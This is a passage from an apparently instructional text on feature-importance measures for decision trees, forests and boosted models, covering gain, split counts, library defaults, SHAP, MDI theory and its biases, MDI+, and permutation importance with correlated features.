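A comparison in the paper shows that trusting the raw record of past gains is risky. When the algorithm searched only a tenth of the features in each round, choosing those with the highest average past gain raised the loss on new data by 12.7% compared with searching all the features. Kuok and colleagues' version, which also accounts for the uncertainty in each average, left the loss almost unchanged. The experiments tested a way to train models faster, not the quality of explanations, but they show that a feature that looks weak in the early rounds may not be.

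### Total gain, average gain, split count and cover

Software for boosted trees offers several scores under the name of feature importance. XGBoost's *Python API Reference* lists five:

- total gain, the sum of the gains from all splits on the feature
- average gain, which is the total gain divided by the number of those splits
- split count, the number of splits on the feature
- average cover, a measure of how many rows those splits handle on average
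- total cover, the corresponding sum

Only total gain sums the loss reduction over all of a feature's splits. Lundberg and colleagues explain split count by noting that the algorithm picks the most informative split each time, so a feature that it picks often is probably informative. In XGBoost, cover is the sum H of the second derivatives of the loss rather than an exact row count, so with a yes/no target, rows that the model already predicts with near certainty add almost nothing to it.

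The scores can disagree completely. Suppose a boosted model of rents has three features and these totals (the figures are invented):

| Feature | Split count | Total gain | Average gain | Average cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 40 | 8,000 | 200 | 500 |
| Age | 100 | 3,000 | 30 | 60 |
| Sea view | 2 | 1,800 | 900 | 400 |

Floor area ranks first by total gain and sea view ranks last. Sea view ranks first by average gain and age ranks last. Sea view has the lowest split count and age has the highest, because the trees use age for many small corrections near the leaves. Average cover gives another order, with floor area first, sea view second and age third.

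A tree can split on a yes/no feature such as sea view only once along any path, because all the flats in each resulting group have the same value. Age has many possible thresholds, so a tree can split on it several times along the same path. Split count therefore partly measures how finely the algorithm can divide a feature.

Average gain has a different flaw. A useful split lowers it whenever the split's gain is below the feature's current average. If sea view got a third split with a gain of 100, the model would rely on it slightly more and its total gain would rise from 1,800 to 1,900, but its average gain would drop from 900 to 633. Average gain is still useful for measuring how much a typical split on a feature reduces the loss, and it can draw attention to a feature that matters a great deal in a few places.

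### What the libraries return by default

An analyst who asks for "feature importance" without further instructions gets a score that depends on the library, the programming language and sometimes the function:

| Library and function | Default score |
|---|---|
| scikit-learn, random forest, `feature_importances_` | MDI, normalised |
| XGBoost in Python, `feature_importances_` | Average gain, normalised |
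| XGBoost in Python, `get_score` | Split count |
| XGBoost in R, importance table | Share of total gain, with cover and split frequency |
| LightGBM in Python, `feature_importances_` | Split count |
| LightGBM in R, `lgb.importance` | Share of total gain, with cover and split frequency |

The scikit-learn documentation defines a feature's importance as the "(normalized) total reduction of the criterion" from that feature (quoted in ikedaosushi, 2018, *scikit-learnのRandomForest.feature_importances_のコードを追う*). The criterion is the impurity measure the forest used for its splits.

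XGBoost has two default importance measures in Python, and MLJAR's *Xgboost Feature Importance Computed in 3 Ways with Python* compares them. The scikit-learn-style interface returns average gain, while `get_score`, in the library's own interface, returns split counts. LightGBM, another common boosting library, also returns split counts by default in Python and gives total gain only on request. In the invented rent model, the most important feature is therefore sea view by XGBoost's average gain, age by LightGBM's split counts, and floor area by the main column of either library's table in R.

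The same name can mean different things in different libraries and interfaces. "Gain" is an average in XGBoost's Python interface and a total in LightGBM's. In R, XGBoost's importance table gives each feature's share of the total gain, as does LightGBM's *lgb.importance* unless the analyst turns percentages off. "Weight" is the split count in XGBoost's Python interface, but in XGBoost's R table, the "Weight" column appears when the model is linear and holds the coefficients.

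According to the XGBoost 0.81 reference, the library's `get_fscore` function omits features that the trees never use. Its output may therefore have fewer scores than the data has columns, and an analyst who matches the two by position could assign scores to the wrong features.

Defaults also change. An answer in the forum thread *What is the feature importance method for the Sklearn XGBoost?* describes an earlier version of the library, in which `feature_importances_` was the split count divided by the total number of splits. The same line of code produced a different ranking after the default changed. XGBoost is still being developed, and version 3.3.0 was released in June 2026, so it is safer to request total gain explicitly (`total_gain` in XGBoost, `gain` in LightGBM) and to report the library's version with the scores.

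### No sign and no single prediction

Unlike the sign of a coefficient, an MDI or a total gain doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. In the six flats, age lowers rent and has an MDI of 1,200. If the older flat of each size had the higher rent by the same amount, the splits would reduce the loss equally and age would still have an MDI of 1,200. A feature that raises the prediction in one part of its range and lowers it in another would also have a positive score. To find the direction, an analyst has to look at the predictions.

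The score also does not explain individual predictions. Age has 3% of the total importance in the flats tree, but the tree does not use age in its prediction for the 65 m² flat.

A related calculation, which Lundberg and colleagues call the Saabas method, does apply to a single prediction. It follows the prediction's path through the tree and records how the average target changes at each split. The 65 m² flat starts at the overall average of €830, moves to €705 among flats of up to 70 m², and ends at €810. Both splits use floor area, so its term is −125 + 105 = −€20, and the term for age is zero. For flat F, which has 80 m² and is 50 years old, floor area contributes €250 and age −€60. The terms can be positive or negative, and they add up exactly to the difference between the prediction and the overall average. For a forest, averaging the terms over all the trees gives one number per feature.

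But the terms depend on the order of the questions. Lundberg and colleagues demonstrate this with two tiny trees that predict a risk from fever and cough, with all four combinations of the symptoms equally common. In the first tree, the risk is 80 for someone with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. The two features are interchangeable, but the question about fever comes first. Cough gets twice as much credit as fever only because it comes second. For a person with both symptoms, the average risk rises from 20 to 40 at the question about fever and from 40 to 80 at the question about cough.

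The second tree adds 10 to the risk of everyone with a cough. This makes cough the more informative feature, so the tree tests it first. The average risk rises from 25 to 50 at cough and from 50 to 90 at fever. Cough matters more than in the first tree, but its term falls from 40 to 25.

The importance scores for the whole model behave in the same way. Working out the fall in variance at each split gives

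| Tree | MDI of fever | MDI of cough |
|---|---|---|
| First tree (fever tested first) | 400 | 800 |
| Second tree (cough tested first) | 800 | 625 |

In the second tree, cough's gain falls below fever's although cough's effect has grown. Split count also wrongly ranks fever above cough, because the feature that comes second appears in both branches. Lundberg and colleagues call such methods inconsistent and conclude that neither gain nor split count reliably measures a feature's overall importance. Permutation importance correctly ranks cough above fever in this tree.

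This is a serious objection to the scores of a single tree, but it applies less to a forest. If each split considers only one randomly chosen feature, half of the trees start with fever and half with cough. Averaged over these trees, both features have an MDI of 600 on the first tree's data. On the second tree's data, cough has 825 and fever 600, which is the right order. Scornet likewise finds that when features interact, only an average over many trees gives a stable MDI. A boosted model that considers every feature at every split lacks this benefit, because each of its trees tends to split on the strongest feature first.

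SHAP values average each feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be revealed. For a person with both symptoms, fever and cough each get 30 points in the first tree, while fever gets 30 and cough gets 35 in the second. Lundberg and colleagues showed the first tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the rise in risk from 20 to 80 between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split. Some people gave more to fever, the first question in the tree, and fewer still gave more to cough, as the Saabas method does.

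## What loss-reduction importance measures

The importance scores of a single tree add up to the variance that the tree explains. It is harder to determine how much of this total belongs to each feature. People ranked features by MDI for years without a general proof of what it estimates in Breiman's forests. Scornet provided one for numerical targets when the features are independent and do not interact.

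The target is then a sum of separate contributions plus noise:

y = m₁(x₁) + m₂(x₂) + … + noise

Each contribution mⱼ can be any continuous function. In Scornet's setting, every feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the noise is normally distributed. If the trees are deep enough and the dataset is large enough, the MDI of each feature gets arbitrarily close to the variance of its own contribution, Var(mⱼ(xⱼ)). Any method that divides the explained variance among the features would have to give the same values here, and permutation importance also gives them, up to a factor of 2. The trees must stop growing before every leaf holds a single row, because the scores of fully grown trees also include the noise.

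The table of six flats happens to meet both conditions. Every age occurs with every floor area, and the older flat is €120 cheaper at each size. The average rents for the three sizes are €600, €810 and €1,080, and their variance is 38,600. The average rents for the two ages are €890 and €770, and their variance is 3,600. These variances equal the MDIs of floor area and age in the tree with a third question.

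### The link between importance and coefficients

If each contribution is a straight line, so that mⱼ(xⱼ) = αⱼxⱼ, its variance is αⱼ² times the variance of the feature. A feature that spreads evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so

MDI of xⱼ = αⱼ² / 12

For a target with coefficients 3, 2 and 1:

| Coefficient | MDI | Share of total MDI | Share of summed coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
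| 3 | 0.750 | 64% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.333 | 29% | 33% |
| 1 | 0.083 | 7% | 17% |

Scornet also works out how much each split contributes. The best threshold for a linear contribution is the middle of the range, and the first split there reduces the variance by α²/16. Splitting both halves in the middle reduces it by a quarter of that amount, and each later round of splits reduces it by a quarter as much as the round before. The total reduction is α²/16 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = α²/12.

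Three quarters of a feature's importance comes from the first split on it, and a shallow tree may never split on the weaker features. With coefficients 3, 2 and 1 and two splits per path, the tree splits on the first feature and then on the second, so their shares of the total importance are 69%, 31% and 0%. With five splits per path, the shares are 65%, 29% and 6%, which is close to the limit as depth increases.

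The standardised coefficient is α times the feature's standard deviation, so in this setting MDI is exactly the square of the standardised coefficient. In the flats example, the standardised coefficients are 196 and −60, and their squares (before rounding) are 38,400 and 3,600. Rents rise by €210 from 40 to 60 m² and by €270 from 60 to 80 m². The MDI of floor area is 200 higher than its squared coefficient because the tree fits this uneven increase, which a straight line cannot.

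MDI squares the coefficient, so it loses the sign and makes strong features look more dominant. A feature with three times the coefficient of another has nine times the importance. The square root in Friedman's relative influence restores the 3-to-1 ratio.

Recording a feature on another scale also affects the two methods differently. Replacing floor area with its logarithm keeps the flats in the same order, so a tree can make the same splits and the MDI stays the same in the limit. A linear model would have to fit a different curve, and its standardised coefficient would change.

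### Why interactions have no natural owner

Scornet proves a weaker result for features that interact. If the features fall into two independent groups and interact only within their own group, the scores in each group add up to the variance of that group's contribution. The way this total is divided among the group's features can depend on the tree.

A multiplicative model demonstrates this. With two features and a convenient constant, the target is

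y = 16 × x₁ × x₂ + noise

The two features play identical roles. Splitting both at 0.5 creates four equally large groups, and the average target is 1 when both features are low, 3 when only one is high, and 9 when both are high. Suppose the tree splits on x₁ first. The averages on the two sides are 2 and 6, so the variance falls by 4. The splits on x₂ then separate 1 from 3 on one side and 3 from 9 on the other, which reduces the variance by 1 and 9, or 5 on average. So the importance is 4 for x₁ and 5 for x₂. A tree that starts with x₂ makes the same predictions, but its scores are reversed. The difference between the two trees' scores remains if both continue with the same further splits.

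On their own, x₁ and x₂ each account for a variance of 4. The remaining 1 comes from their interaction, because the effect of each depends on the other. The feature that the tree tests second gets all the importance from this interaction.

The same calculation explains the odd scores for fever and cough in the two trees of Lundberg and colleagues. Model A predicts a risk of 80 for people with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Model B predicts the same, plus 10 for anyone with a cough. A quarter of the people fall in each leaf.

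In model A, people with a fever have an average risk of 40 and people without one have an average of 0, so fever alone accounts for a variance of 400. Cough alone also accounts for 400. The total variance is 1,200, which leaves 400 for the interaction. In model B, the averages with and without a cough are 50 and 0, so the variance from cough alone rises to 625, while fever alone and the interaction still account for 400 each.

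| | Fever alone | Cough alone | Interaction | MDI of fever | MDI of cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, fever first | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Model B, cough first | 400 | 625 | 400 | 800 | 625 |

Cough's score falls in model B because cough moved to the top of the tree and lost the 400 for the interaction, which was more than the 225 it gained. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), an earlier version of the work, describes such scores as similar to introducing the features in a single order, that of the tree's path. Dividing the interaction equally between the symptoms gives the same scores as averaging the scores from trees that start with each symptom.

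### SHAP values

SHAP values apply this averaging over orders to a single prediction. Lloyd Shapley proposed the averaging in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a game among cooperating players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the amount to divide is the difference between one prediction and the average prediction.

Let S be a set of features whose values are known, and let f(S) be the model's average prediction when only those values are known. With M features in total, the SHAP value of feature i is

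φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when feature i becomes known after those in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the two sets with one feature, and 1/3 for the set with both other features.

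For a person with both symptoms in model B, the four average predictions are

- 25 when nothing is known
- 45 when only the fever is known
- 50 when only the cough is known
- 90 when both are known

Fever adds 20 points if it comes first (45 − 25) and 40 if it comes second (90 − 50), so its SHAP value is the average, 30. Cough adds 25 if it comes first and 45 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 35. The two values add up to 65 points, the difference between the average risk and this person's risk.

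Lundberg and colleagues also define SHAP interaction values, which isolate the part of a prediction that exists only when both features are present. Here that part is 90 − 45 − 50 + 25 = 20 points. Fever alone adds 20 points and cough alone adds 25, and ordinary SHAP values add half of the interaction to each.

Averaging the absolute SHAP values over all cases can give a global score for each feature. In model A, fever and cough both average 20. In model B, fever stays at 20 and cough rises to 25, so cough now ranks above fever, which matches the change in the model.

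Computing SHAP values directly from the formula takes too long for most models, because 100 features can form about 10³⁰ sets. Lundberg and colleagues developed Tree SHAP, which avoids this by using the structure of the tree. When the algorithm reaches a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that matches the feature's value. When the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training rows. It handles all the sets in a single pass by tracking what proportion of the sets of each size reaches each leaf, since the weights in the SHAP formula depend on set size. The SHAP values of a sum of trees are the sums of their SHAP values, so the algorithm can process the trees one at a time. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, instead of doubling with every additional feature. Lundberg and colleagues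 report that explaining a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, takes 0.08 seconds.

### What the guarantee covers

SHAP's main selling point is a uniqueness theorem. Once the analyst has decided how to compute f(S), SHAP values are the only way of dividing a prediction into one amount per feature that has all of these properties:

- Local accuracy: the amounts and the average prediction add up to the prediction.
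- Missingness: a feature that is already missing from the input gets zero.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature has a larger effect, the amount for that feature does not fall.

The Saabas method has the first two properties but not the third. In the 34-person study, the most common answer was an equal split, which modestly supports treating interchangeable features alike. The study did not test consistency, because participants would also have needed to see model B.

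The theorem doesn't settle how to compute f(S), and the choice matters when features are correlated. Suppose 40% of people have both symptoms, 40% have neither, and 10% have each symptom alone. The average risk in model B is now 37. For a person with both symptoms, the exact SHAP values depend on whether a known fever changes the probability of a cough. Tree SHAP gives different answers again, because it uses the training rows only as they pass through the tree:

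| Calculation | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, using the correlation | 25.5 | 27.5 |
| Exact, ignoring the correlation | 24 | 29 |
| Tree SHAP, fever tested first | 37.5 | 15.5 |
| Tree SHAP, cough tested first | 12 | 41 |

When the tree tests cough first and only the fever is known, tree SHAP sends half of the weight down each branch because half of all people cough, even though 80% of people with a fever do. If the tree tests fever first, the algorithm reaches the cough test among people with a fever and uses the 80%. Although the two trees make identical predictions for everyone, their explanations again depend on the order of the tests, which SHAP was supposed to make irrelevant. Averaging over the two trees gives 24.75 for fever and 28.25 for cough, close to both exact versions, so a varied forest is less affected by this problem than a single tree.

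A SHAP value also describes the model's output, regardless of how close that output is to the target. If a forest has learned to predict rents partly from the last digit of the landlord's phone number, the digit gets SHAP values as large as its effect on the predictions, even if it makes predictions for new flats less accurate.

Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021), in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*, add that tree SHAP's scores are only as relevant as the model they explain. When a forest chooses the best of several candidate features at each split, strong features can crowd out others that carry similar information. SHAP values then accurately reflect how little the model uses the weaker features, but they are a poor guide to how informative those features are. Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear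 Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability*, object more broadly that SHAP, MDI and permutation importance have unclear scientific meaning because an algorithm defines each score. They add that researchers have often found the resulting rankings unstable.

It is uncertain whether SHAP's advantage over simpler scores matters in practice. Lundberg and Lee trained a boosted model on gene measurements from 518 participants in an Alzheimer's study to predict a cognitive score. When they grouped participants whose predictions had similar explanations, groups based on SHAP values accounted for more of the variation in the score than groups based on the Saabas method. But Sutera and colleagues found that the two methods gave nearly the same explanations for a forest of 1,000 trees that recognised handwritten digits, with an average correlation close to 1 between the sizes of their scores.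 The trees split at random thresholds, so they varied widely, and averaging them may have removed most of the order effects that SHAP is designed to correct.

### Importance as information

MDI can be a Shapley value too, for a different game. Gilles Louppe and colleagues showed in 2013 what it measures in totally randomised trees, which pick the feature for each split at random without comparing it with any other. Their result requires that the features and the target are categories, that each split creates one branch for every category, and that entropy is the impurity. It also assumes unlimited rows and trees. With p features, the MDI of feature x is then

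MDI of x = Σ I(y; x | B) / [ C(p, k) × (p − k) ]

The sum runs over all sets B of other features, k is the number of features in B, and C(p, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of p. The conditional mutual information I(y; x | B) is the average drop in the entropy of the target y from learning x when the features in B are already known.

Sutera and colleagues noticed that the weights are the same as in Shapley's formula. Under Louppe's conditions, MDI is therefore exactly the Shapley value of a game in which the value of a set of features is the information it provides about the target. This game divides the information that the features provide over the whole population, rather than a single prediction as in SHAP.

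With two features, the formula averages the information x provides by itself and the information it adds when the other feature is known. If the disease adds 4 instead of 3 to the blood marker from the discussion of suppressors, healthy women have a reading of 10, sick women and healthy men have 14, and sick men have 18. Half of the people are men and half of each sex is ill, so the target has an entropy of 1 bit.

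| Feature | Information by itself | Information when the other is known | MDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Sex | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Sex is a suppressor. It is unrelated to the disease but gets a quarter of the importance because it resolves the ambiguous reading of 14. MDI therefore also fails the test that Haufe and colleagues propose, which requires every feature with a significant score to be associated with the target. Under Louppe's conditions, a score of zero means that the feature adds no information, whichever other features are known.

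Most forests compare several features at each split. If these trees also consider both features, every tree splits on the marker first, because sex alone provides no information. The marker gets 0.5 bits, and sex, the suppressor, gets the other 0.5 for resolving the ambiguous readings. The two features now tie, although the data and the 1-bit total are unchanged.

Sutera and colleagues show that, after this change, the scores of fully developed trees still add up to all the information in the features, and a feature that is irrelevant in every context still gets zero. But features that contribute equally in Shapley's sense may get different scores, and a relevant feature can get zero if the trees always choose other features over it. A feature is certain to get a positive score only if it provides information that no combination of the others does. The exact result also doesn't hold for the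 usual yes/no questions about numerical features.

Even so, Sutera and colleagues do not recommend abandoning the comparison. When the number of rows is limited, choosing better splits may make the estimates more precise, although it also changes what they estimate. They tested this on a seven-segment digit display. As the trees compared more segments at each split, MDI shifted towards two of them and away from the rest. Global scores based on tree SHAP also shifted, so switching to SHAP does not remove the effect.

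A local version of MDI adds up each feature's reductions in impurity along the path of one prediction. In the bank's loan tree, for a borrower who missed a payment and has a higher income, the Gini index starts at 0.5, falls to 0.375 after the split on payment history and returns to 0.5 after the split on income. Payment history gets 0.125 and income gets −0.125, because knowing this borrower's income makes the outcome less certain. Averaging the local scores over all 100 loans gives the ordinary MDIs, 0.1875 for payment history and 0.075 for income.

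### A tree as a regression on its own splits

Agarwal and colleagues build on the fact that a decision tree is itself a linear model, with one column for each split instead of one for each original feature. If a split sends n₁ rows left and n₂ rows right, its column contains √(n₂/n₁) for the left rows, −√(n₁/n₂) for the right rows, and 0 for rows that never reach the split. An ordinary linear regression on these columns reproduces the tree's predictions exactly.

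For the flats tree with two questions per path, the regression looks like this:

| | Area, split at 70 m² | Area, split at 50 m² | Age, split at 30 years | Prediction (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flats A and B | 0.71 | 1 | 0 | 600 |
| Flats C and D | 0.71 | −1 | 0 | 810 |
| Flat E | −1.41 | 0 | 1 | 1,140 |
| Flat F | −1.41 | 0 | −1 | 1,020 |
| Coefficient | −177 | −105 | 60 | |

The constant is 830, so the prediction for flat A is 830 − 125 − 105 = €600. The columns are uncorrelated on the training rows, so collinearity does not affect their coefficients, even when the original features are strongly correlated. Tree instability comes from the choice of splits.

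In this regression, a feature's MDI divided by the total variance equals the R² from keeping only that feature's columns. Keeping only the two area columns gives predictions of €600, €810 and €1,080 for the three sizes. These explain 91% of the variance in rents, which is floor area's MDI of 38,600 divided by the total variance of 42,200. The age column alone explains 2.8%, or 1,200 / 42,200. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this equality holds for every feature in every regression tree.

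Seen this way, MDI has some weaknesses. It measures R² on the same rows that the algorithm used to choose the splits, which favours features that fit the training data by chance. The columns are step functions, so approximating a smooth slope takes many steps. Squared error may also be the wrong measure for a yes/no target or for data with extreme outliers.

Agarwal and colleagues' alternative, MDI+, changes the regression accordingly:

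1. Next to the split columns for each feature, it adds the feature itself, so that the model can represent a straight line directly.
2. It replaces the ordinary regression with a penalised one, such as ridge regression, or logistic regression for a yes/no target.
3. For each row, it predicts the target from one feature's columns at a time, with all other columns at their averages and with coefficients that it estimated without that row.
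4. It compares these predictions with the actual targets, using R² or another measure that suits the problem, and averages the result over the trees.

The new regressions also predict well. Agarwal and colleagues tested them on 24 drug response tasks with 472 samples and 5,000 features. The new model beat an ordinary forest in 17 of the 18 tasks where the forest's R² was above 0.1, with an average improvement of 4.4%. In simulations where the important features were known, MDI+ often identified those features more than 10% better than the next best method. *Local MDI+* (2025) extends the approach to individual predictions.

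MDI+ requires the analyst to make more choices, including the type of regression, the penalty and the measure of accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues suggest discarding any combination that predicts worse than the forest, then choosing the remaining one with the most stable feature ranking. But MDI+ scores describe the new regressions, whose predictions can differ from those of the original forest. This is a problem for a bank that has to explain the forest it used to reject an applicant, but not for a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response.

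## Errors in tree importance from noise and correlated features

A feature that has nothing to do with the target almost always gets a positive MDI if the trees split on it. The tree-building algorithm picks the split that most reduces impurity on the training rows, and MDI is computed from the reduction on those same rows. In a small table, some split on a useless feature will separate the targets a little by chance. No split can increase the average impurity, so no negative scores cancel the positive ones.

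Features with many possible splits gain the most importance by chance. Suppose that two of four loans defaulted, so the Gini index is 0.5, and that three features are all unrelated to default. A yes/no feature that puts two loans on each side offers only one split. That split separates the defaults from the other loans perfectly a third of the time and not at all otherwise, so it reduces the Gini index by 0.17 on average. A numerical feature with four different values offers three thresholds, and the best of them reduces the index by 0.28 on average. The third feature is a category with a different value for each loan, such as the borrower's street. There are seven ways to sort the streets into two groups, and one of them always separates the defaults from the other loans, so the reduction is always 0.5.

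### Five useless features

In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (2007), Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues tested this on simulated tables of 120 cases each. The target was yes or no with equal probability, and none of the five features was related to it. One feature was continuous and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. A tree can split a continuous feature with 120 different values at 119 thresholds, and it can divide 20 categories into two groups in 524,287 ways.

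An unbiased measure would give the five features the same average importance over the 1,000 runs. Gini importance strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories. Split counts had a similar but weaker bias. Permutation importance averaged about zero for every feature, but it varied more between runs for features with more categories, so the 20-category feature could look important in any single run.

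In a second simulation, the two-category feature did predict the target, which was "yes" for 30% of cases in one category and 70% in the other. Gini importance still failed to identify this feature. The bias also made the predictions worse. An ordinary forest misclassified 40% of new cases, while a model that used only the informative feature would have misclassified 30%.

More data may not solve the problem. Zhou and Hooker (2019), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, ran a similar simulation with 1,000 rows, and all five useless features again had positive scores. When they made the two-category feature informative, it ranked first for a yes/no target only if its correlation with the target was above about 0.2. For a numerical target, its effect had to exceed about 0.6 standard deviations of the noise. They warn that an analyst who uses these scores to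 screen features could discard gender, which has few values, and keep age, even where gender is the better predictor.

### Why deeper trees are worse

Near the top of a tree, a split on a strong feature usually reduces the loss more than splits that help only by chance. Further down, the tree has already used most of the real signal, and the splits increasingly fit noise. Scornet shows that if every leaf ends up with a single row, the tree reproduces its training targets exactly, so the importance scores add up to the entire variance of the target, including the noise.

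Suppose the features account for a variance of 40,000 in monthly rents and random differences between landlords add 10,000. In fully grown trees, the importance scores add up to about 50,000, so a fifth of the total is noise. If the random differences had a variance of 160,000, noise would make up four fifths. Random forests normally use fully grown trees, but Scornet advises never computing MDI from such trees.

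Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, worked out how fast the problem grows. Let n be the number of rows, p the number of features, d the maximum depth of the tree and m the smallest number of rows allowed in a leaf. The expected total MDI of all the useless features is then at most

C × d × log(np) / m

where C is a constant. The m appears because the average of m noisy targets has a variance proportional to 1/m, so small groups differ more by chance. The rest of the formula reflects the choice of splits. A tree of depth d can form up to about (np)ᵈ different groups of rows, and the largest chance difference among that many groups grows with the logarithm of their number, which is d × log(np).

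Doubling the minimum leaf size therefore halves the bound if the depth stays the same, and in practice larger leaves also make the tree shallower. Adding useless features has a much weaker effect. With 1,000 rows, going from 100 features to 10,000 raises the bound by only 40%. The proof assumes the useless features are independent of the useful ones and of each other, so it doesn't cover useless features correlated with useful ones.

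An analyst can reduce the bias by requiring larger leaves or by counting only the splits in the upper levels of the trees. Li and colleagues expect the bias to be very small once every leaf has more than about √n rows, which is about 32 rows in a table of 1,000. But the best leaf size for explanation may not be the best for prediction.

### Choosing splits more fairly

Strobl and colleagues recommend a forest of conditional inference trees instead. At each node, the algorithm first tests how strongly each feature is associated with the target and picks the one with the smallest p-value. The test takes the number of categories into account, so a feature with 20 categories needs a stronger association than a feature with two to reach the same p-value. The algorithm then looks for the best split on the chosen feature.

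This removed the bias from individual trees, but the bootstrap still left some in the forest. Drawing rows with replacement omits some and repeats others, which exaggerates chance patterns. For a useless yes/no feature in a large table, the chi-squared statistic, a standard measure of association, averages about 1 in the original rows and about 2 in a bootstrap sample. The distortion is worse for features with many categories. Strobl and colleagues therefore trained each tree on rows drawn without replacement. They used 63.2% of the rows, the average share of distinct rows in a bootstrap sample.

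With both changes, permutation importance ranked the informative feature first in 99.4% of runs, compared with 92.8% for an ordinary forest. When the signal was much weaker, with 45% "yes" in one category and 55% in the other, the rates were 37.0% and 19.4%, compared with 20% for guessing among the five features. The new forest also had a lower prediction error rate with the strong signal, 34% instead of 40%. On real data about RNA editing in plants, the improvement was only about one percentage point.

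### Scoring splits on other rows

Another approach keeps the ordinary forest but scores its splits on different data. Zhou and Hooker compare MDI to a model's training error, which is usually too low because the model was fitted to the same data. Each tree's bootstrap sample leaves out about a third of the rows, called out-of-bag rows, which can serve as test data for that tree.

Recalculating the impurity on the out-of-bag rows does not remove the error from noise, because this method gives credit for a chance difference in either direction. Suppose a tree splits flats by whether the house number is odd or even. In the training rows, the average rent happens to be €780 for odd numbers and €880 for even ones, so with equal groups, the split reduces the variance by 50² = 2,500. In the out-of-bag rows, the averages are €840 and €820. The pattern has reversed, but the recalculated decrease is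 still positive, at 10² = 100.

The measure that Li and colleagues propose, MDI-oob, combines the two sets of rows. It takes the amounts by which the split moved the prediction, here −50 for odd numbers and +50 for even ones, and averages their product with the out-of-bag rents:

½ × (−50 × 840 + 50 × 820) = −500

On the training rows, the same calculation gives the original 2,500. On new rows, a useless split is as likely to get a negative score as a positive one, and over many trees the scores roughly cancel. Zhou and Hooker's own correction also uses test data, and they prove that the expected score of a useless feature is zero.

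Li and colleagues compared these methods on simulated data with 1,000 rows, 50 features and a yes/no target. The five relevant features all had fairly few possible values, which is the hardest case for MDI. The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen relevant feature scores higher than a randomly chosen useless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measure | Deep trees (leaves of 1 row or more) | Shallow trees (leaves of 100 rows or more) |
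|---|---|---|
| MDI | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Impurity recalculated on out-of-bag rows | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| SHAP | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Conditional inference forest | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Zhou and Hooker's correction | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| MDI-oob | 0.76 | 0.75 |

With deep trees, ordinary MDI did much worse than guessing because it systematically ranked irrelevant features with many values above relevant features with few. Using larger leaves was enough to raise its score from 0.12 to 0.63. SHAP also did worse with deep trees, since a forest that has fitted noise uses irrelevant features in its predictions.

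The corrections can't recover a signal that is too weak. When the noise in a numerical target had 100 times the variance of the signal, no method scored above 0.54 with deep trees. The two corrections that use out-of-bag data performed about equally well overall, although Zhou and Hooker object that Li and colleagues have not proved that their method removes the bias completely.

### Permutation importance and impossible flats

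Permutation importance avoids impurity altogether. After training the model, the analyst shuffles one feature's column, leaves the other columns alone, and computes the loss again:

permutation importance = average loss with the feature shuffled − average loss with the original data

Shuffling a feature keeps its values but breaks their connection to the target and to the other features. On rows the model hasn't seen, shuffling a useless feature is about as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. The result depends on the particular shuffle, so Strobl and colleagues advise repeating the analysis with several random seeds before interpreting the result.

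For a linear model with squared loss, the average increase in loss over all shuffles is exactly twice the squared standardised coefficient. In the rent formula for the six flats, this gives 76,800 for floor area and 7,200 for age. One weakness of the method is that shuffling even a relevant feature makes little difference when the model predicts poorly, as happened with the simulated forest in the table above.

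Correlated features cause a more serious problem. Suppose two flats have ceilings 2.5 m high. One has a floor area of 40 m² and a volume of 100 m³, and the other has 80 m² and 200 m³. If shuffling swaps their floor areas but leaves their volumes unchanged, the first flat's ceiling becomes 1.25 m high and the second's becomes 5 m. The model then has to predict rents for flats that do not exist. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men.

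Hooker and Mentch tested the effect of correlated features on simulated data with 2,000 rows and ten features. The target was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise, so the correct ranking was known. When all the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models agreed on the ranking. When two features with a coefficient of 1 had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, the forests and neural networks ranked them above three other features with the same coefficient, and often above one with a coefficient of 1.2. The linear models still ranked the pair correctly.

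The difference comes from how the models extrapolate. A linear formula continues in a straight line beyond the data, which was correct here because the target was linear. A forest has no training rows for flats with a large area and a small volume, so its trees base their predictions on flats that are large in both respects or small in both. In another simulation with two strongly correlated features, only one affected the target. In regions without training data, the forest's predictions also changed with the irrelevant feature, so shuffling that feature increased the error.

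Hooker and Mentch recommend removing the feature and retraining the model, or shuffling it only among similar rows. But these methods also change what the score means. In the earlier example of the 200 flats, area and volume each had a coefficient of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, with rent in hundreds of euros. The best linear formula has an average squared error of 1, which rises by the following amounts:

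| What happens to floor area | Rise in squared error |
|---|---|
| Shuffled among all flats | 2.00 |
| Shuffled among flats with the same volume | 0.04 |
| Removed, with the model retrained | 0.02 |

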